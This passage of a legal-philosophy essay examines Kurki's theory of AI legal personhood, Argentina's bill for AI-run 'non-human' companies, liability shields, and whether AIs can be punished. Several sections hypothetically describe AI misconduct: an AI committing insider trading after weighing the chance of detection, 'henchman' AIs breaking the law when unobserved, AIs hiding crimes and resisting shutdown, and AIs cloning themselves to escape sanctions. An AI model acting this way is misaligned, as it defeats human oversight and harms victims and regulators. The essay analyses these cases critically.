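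The practical lesson, that nobody can shut the company down when it goes wrong under total separation, is easier to accept. A legislature that kept every AI company at S2 would avoid the moral error, provided that whoever held the power to revoke was willing to use it.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina may legislate for companies like those in Bayern's thought experiment. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's company law. President Javier Milei promoted the bill in a *Financial Times* article on 4 June, to which his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, contributed. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), Milei described a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would operate. It could have human shareholders but would not need them, and it would have to disclose its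 ultimate beneficial owners.

The bill contains two new company forms. The automated company is a subtype of corporation that software or robots manage (Convergencialatina, *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote*). It does its ordinary business without employees and must include "Automated" in its name, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The other form is based on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. This form is the more autonomous of the two, but it still needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*). A human promoter must also accept unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

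The proposal therefore does not fit in a single place in Kurki's table. An automated company with one shareholder, which the bill allows, would be at S2 if the shareholder could close it down, much like the bank's subsidiary. It would be at I2 if somebody could cancel the AI's contracts and at I3 if nobody could. With many shareholders, the company could be a legal person like an ordinary company, but this would not make the AI a legal person. A company without shareholders would come close to S3, as long as nobody else could dissolve it. The human representative would move a DAO down towards I2 for acts that need a signature. The promoter's liability would reduce the DAO's separateness only at the beginning.

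In *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, a report for the news agency EFE, Pessarini (2026) describes the bill as giving legal personality to artificial intelligence. On Kurki's theory, this could be true only of the version with no shareholders. The other versions would give people a new kind of company and let them put software in charge of it.

The government has since retreated from that version. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced an amendment that would require someone to be responsible for each automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation. Bullrich spoke of responsible natural persons, but El Día also reports that the responsible party could be a legal person, which might be another company. Unless a human with some assets is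 answerable for that second company, the amendment would do little more than add a name to the register. Pessarini reports that the bill was still in committee in late September.

### Shedding liability

The main objection to such companies is that people will use them to escape their debts. This worry is older than AI, and in 2023 Kurki listed it among the live political questions about ordinary companies, whose owners may exploit limited liability to avoid responsibility. The experts Pessarini consulted accuse Milei of turning Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Ybarra (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* that Sturzenegger told the Senate there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe.

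Milei thinks such companies can't exist without limited liability, because their AIs will exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments. He compares it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The comparison shows that investors will fund risky ventures if they can lose no more than they put in. But people ran that company, and if an AI makes all the decisions, there may be no director for creditors to pursue. When a modern company commits fraud, creditors can often pursue the directors who arranged it, even if the shareholders' personal assets are protected.

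On Kurki's separateness scale, creditors at S1 can reach everything the owner has. At S2 the company's creditors can reach only the company's assets, though the owner's creditors can reach those too. The owner keeps control and can take out profits. At S3 the founder is still safe from the company's debts but has to give up the company. A firm that wants to shed liability would therefore usually prefer S2, especially combined with I3, where it can also say that it had no part in the decision. Kurki remarks that a bank might recuse itself from its AI's trades "for some reason", and avoiding blame would be a plausible one.

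On Kurki's theory, the AI in that position is not a legal person, so a ban on AI personhood that follows his definition would leave the most attractive liability shield in place. S3 can also cause harm, since the tycoon gives up AI Inc. but still hopes to profit from his land.

The scale doesn't measure how much money the company has, though, which may matter most to its creditors. An independent AI company with $10 million and good insurance is a better debtor than a bankrupt human owner. A bank that lends to an AI company can inspect its accounts, charge more interest or demand a guarantee from its founder. A pedestrian run over by the company's van never agreed to deal with it, and she will find out what it owns only when she tries to collect. A legislature could protect people like her by requiring minimum capital or insurance, much as Virginia requires insurance from the operators of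 delivery robots.

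## Can an AI be held responsible for crimes and harm?

Compulsory insurance would compensate the injured pedestrian, but it would leave open who, if anyone, had done wrong. In the responsibility context, Kurki considers whether the AI could be the wrongdoer. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, he mainly asks whether punishing an AI would make sense at all, and mostly leaves aside whether and when anyone should do it.

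When Kurki discusses holding an AI responsible for crimes, he has in mind one that understands the law and can plan around it. He imagines an AI that owns property, trades in shares and works out that insider trading is the best way to maximise its profits. After weighing the risk of detection and the likely sanctions, it decides that the crime is worth it and starts collecting inside information. When the authorities detect this, the AI, not its designers, pays large fines and compensates the people who lost money. By contrast, the threat of legal sanctions could not have changed what the robot did in a much-cited "homicide" from 1981. An employee at a Japanese motorcycle factory entered a restricted zone to maintain the robot without shutting it down properly, and it pushed him against another machine and killed him.

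### Why not build AIs that never break the law?

One might reply that nobody should build such a thing. Kurki calls this the "angelic ideal". Designers could rule out particular acts, such as killing and fraud. Or the law could give AIs duties without sanctions and require programmers to make their AIs always obey them. These AIs would have to understand the law. If either approach worked, we would never need to hold an AI responsible.

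Kurki has three replies. First, a programmer may refuse to make an AI obey the law, and instead build one that understands the law but treats a sanction as one more cost. Second, breaking a legal duty can leave everyone better off. In his example, a family of four has booked one of the three suites in a small hotel when a family of twelve asks for the whole hotel. The owner cannot reach the smaller family, so he moves them to a hotel across the road at a 30 per cent discount. Both families and both hotels gain, but the owner has broken a contract, and the creator of a hotel-managing AI would probably want it to do the same. Third, an AI may be mistaken about what the law requires. The law seldom excuses people for such mistakes, so perhaps an AI should face sanctions too, or at least pay for the harm.

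The hotel story gives Kurki's argument less support than it needs, because nobody punishes a hotel for moving a guest. The Smiths could at most claim compensation. Kurki gives an example closer to a real offence in a footnote, where he notes that Google programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the speed limit when keeping to it would be dangerous.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, defend a more moderate version of the ideal. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require people to design agents that refuse illegal orders, especially where the agents exercise government power. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law when they expect to get away with it. They care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and they are open to letting an agent take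 some legal risk. That leaves room for the hotel manager and for honest mistakes. One good reason for such leeway is that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

For the programmer who refuses, the 2025 article suggests requiring proof that an agent follows the law before it can be deployed in high-stakes settings. A programmer who tries and fails is harder to deal with. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves stress that current training methods give no strong guarantee of obedience and frequently fail in leading models, so an AI could commit a crime even though its designer had done everything the law required. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that even an AI that obeys the law could cause harm, because some actions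 that are harmless when people take them could do damage at the speed and scale of AI, and existing law may not forbid them.

O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI with duties but no rights a "legal actor" rather than a legal person, because they think legal persons have both. Kurki would say that an entity with only legal responsibility has purely onerous legal personhood. The label could matter in a state such as Idaho, which bans AI personhood without defining it.

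### Deterring a machine

Kurki argues that punishing an AI can make sense because punishment could deter it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insider trade would earn an AI $10 million, and that regulators have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the trade and making the AI pay $30 million in fines and compensation. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million, so the trade is worth $4 million on average and the AI goes ahead. If regulators raise their chance of detection to 40 per cent, the expected penalty rises to $12 million. The trade now loses $2 million on average, so the AI obeys the law, whether or not it can feel fear or shame.

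Fines can deter an AI only if it owns enough. If the AI has only $15 million, including the profit from the trade, a court can take no more than that. Even with a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to $6 million, and the crime is profitable again.

A court could instead threaten to disable the AI. Kurki argues that this would work even if the AI had no self-interest, because it would recognise that it could not achieve its goals once disabled. In 2023 he also lists reprogramming, destruction and "forced labour", meaning the use of the system for a specific purpose. He had mentioned forcible modification in 2019, but only in a footnote on Chopra and White.

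In *Should AIs be people too?*, Mark Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, doubts that taking money from an AI punishes it the way a fine punishes a person, or that threatening to switch it off is anything like threatening a person with prison. Kurki can reply that the AI doesn't need to suffer as a person would, as long as the threat changes what it does.

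But that reply makes punishment look like a price. A congestion charge also changes what drivers do, but we don't think of it as punishment. A fine differs from a charge because a court imposes it for breaking a rule and so condemns the breach. Kurki's trading AI can understand the rule and that the fine is a response to breaking it, whereas a cow can learn to avoid an electric fence without understanding any rule. That understanding seems enough to make punishing the AI intelligible as a legal practice. It doesn't show that the AI deserves condemnation, and Kurki accepts that punishing AIs may make no sense to a retributivist, who thinks we should punish people because they deserve it.

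Most serious crimes also require a guilty mind, such as an intention to deceive. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an intention may largely consist of a plan or disposition to pursue some end, which an AI could have without conscious experience. Courts could infer an AI's intention from its behaviour, as they usually do with people, or legislators could write separate offences for AIs that don't require a guilty mind. Inferring intention from behaviour fits Kurki's approach, since he already judges an AI's ability to make contracts by its behaviour.

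Threatening to disable an AI raises a problem that fines do not. The threat deters only an AI that treats being disabled as a loss, and such an AI also has a reason to hide its crimes and resist being switched off. O'Keefe and colleagues list deception and resistance to correction among the dangers of goal-directed systems. A safer AI would let people switch it off, but then the threat might not deter it. Designers therefore have good reason not to build the AIs that this threat would deter most effectively.

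### Which copy did it?

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, point to another difficulty. An AI under sanction could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as dishonest owners start a "phoenix company" to escape their old liabilities.

This is especially awkward for Kurki's account of disabling. An AI that minds being disabled only because of its goals has no reason to mind if a copy will go on pursuing them, whereas a burglar with an identical twin still doesn't want to go to prison. A court could order every copy disabled, but this would also stop those doing lawful work for other people. Retraining causes a similar problem, because if the developer has updated the AI between the crime and the trial, it may no longer be disposed to commit the crime. Reprogramming it would then achieve nothing, and reprogramming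 an AI that still had the disposition would be closer to repair than to punishment.

Copies are less of a problem for fines, provided that all the copies depend on the same fund. Losing the money would thwart their shared goal, whichever of them broke the law. The most useful target for a sanction may therefore be the legal platform, with its name and assets, rather than any particular piece of software. Leibo and colleagues similarly propose requiring AIs to register before doing business and allowing a court to revoke the registration. This would work only if the registrar could recognise an AI that came back under another name.

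### Why not blame the programmer?

Kurki responds to the objection that it seems natural to hold programmers or owners responsible instead, since people program AIs to act as they do. He argues that we easily overestimate how well programmers can predict an AI, especially a neural network that learns for itself. He adds that holding the AI responsible doesn't excuse people who deliberately create a criminal AI. Those who create one by accident might benefit from its criminal responsibility, since a robot inclined to break basic norms could decide that its owner was in its way. He compares this to the criminal liability of slaves in the antebellum South, which protected both slave owners and third parties from crimes by slaves.

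O'Keefe and colleagues call slaves the "troublesome historical exception" to the rule that those who bear duties also have rights, and insist that slave codes should not be a model for anything. Kurki compares AIs to slaves only to show that a legal system can hold someone responsible while denying them nearly everything else, and the comparison does show that. But it is poor evidence that the arrangement would work for AIs, because slaves were human beings who could fear punishment for their own sake. If an AI did matter for its own sake, the comparison would be a reason not to give it responsibility alone.

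Kurki's point about prediction is also weaker than it looks. The law often makes employers pay for employees' wrongs that the employers could not have predicted. Punishing the owner may also deter the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that even an AI henchman has reason to avoid wrongs that others could easily detect and trace, because its user might have to pay. If a bank's trading AI aims to make money for the bank, it will take a fine on the bank into account just as it would a fine on itself. Punishing the AI itself adds something mainly when its goals have diverged from its owner's, or when nobody can find an owner to fine.

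### The responsibility gap

In the 2023 book, Kurki discusses these questions as part of the "responsibility gap", the risk that no human can fairly be blamed for what an AI has done. He separates compensation from punishment. Making a self-driving car compensate its victims is one way to fill the gap. But insurance, or a no-fault scheme that pays victims even if nobody was to blame, could compensate them without making the car a person.

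Punishment is more contentious. According to Kurki, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible for civilian deaths, because the weapons cannot be punished. Kurki replies that deterrence may well apply to them. This answers Sparrow if the worry is about discouraging future killings, but not if it is that somebody should deserve the blame for past deaths. Kurki also cites the suggestion that punishing robots could satisfy a human need for revenge, but people can feel avenged without having found anyone who deserved the punishment.

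Kurki then adds a third dimension to his table, the independency of an AI's responsibility, which he measures by asking "where the buck stops". In 2019 he had measured independency mainly by an AI's power to make contracts and other legal decisions. At R1 (assimilation), the law treats the AI's acts as those of its owner or operator. At R2 (partial responsibility), the AI answers in some cases and somebody else, such as its programmers, answers in others. At R3 (full responsibility), the AI answers in virtually all cases. Even at R3, the law could require proof of fault, and someone who tricked the AI into causing harm might have to answer for it instead.

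This is an improvement, because the party that makes a decision may not be the one responsible for it. A bank's software may choose every trade without supervision while the bank is responsible for all of them. Roughly the opposite was true of American slaves, who could face criminal charges but had hardly any legal power over their own affairs. The image of a buck that stops somewhere is less helpful, because it suggests that only one party can be responsible at a time. The law can hold both a careless driver and the driver's employer liable for the same accident. A victim harmed by an AI would usually want to be able to claim against either the AI or its owner, and Kurki's scale doesn't obviously allow for this.

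### Suing an AI that owns nothing

The worst combination for a victim is full responsibility (R3) without any separate assets (S1). Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives the example of an autonomous car that is a legal person. Its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. If that argument succeeded, the victim would lose her claim against the manufacturer, which she would have kept if the law had treated the car as a tool. Chesterman would rather keep people responsible, through traceable code, strict duties of oversight and a requirement to set money aside for possible harm.

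That is harder if no one oversees the AI. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. They borrow a solution from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when its owner doesn't appear. A court could similarly seize the AI's funds or "arrest" its software. The comparison works well for the funds but less well for the software, because a ship is valuable and unique, whereas a copy of a freely available program may be worth nothing at auction. Victims would therefore benefit more from their suggestion that AIs hold registered capital or insurance as a "digital peculium".

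Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a flexible bundle of obligations and compare this view to Kurki's theory, though they think societies can rearrange the bundle more freely than he allows. On their view, a society could hold an AI answerable for harm without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. Kurki could accept most of what they say about responsibility, since he doesn't require consciousness either. But he probably wouldn't regard an arrested ship as a responsible person, because a ship cannot understand a duty or change course to avoid a sanction.

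In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, independent researcher Karsten Brensing (2026) proposes that an AI act through an operating company, which would own assets and answer for harm. To keep a human involved, a holding company controlled by a natural person would own the operating company and keep formal liability, a veto and the power to shut the AI down. Brensing calls this limited legal personhood, but in Kurki's terms the arrangement is at S2, with dependent competences and at most partial responsibility, and the AI would not be a legal person.

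Brensing argues that human liability becomes a formality once people no longer make the decisions, but his veto could become one too. If the person behind the holding company can review what the AI does in time to stop it, there may be little responsibility gap to fill. If the AI acts too fast for that, the veto won't prevent the harm, and the structure mainly gives the victim a company to sue. When that company runs out of money, she can turn to the holding company, which may not have much either. Brensing notes that European courts can look behind a company that people use to evade their legal obligations, but the victim would have to prove such evasion to reach the person in control.
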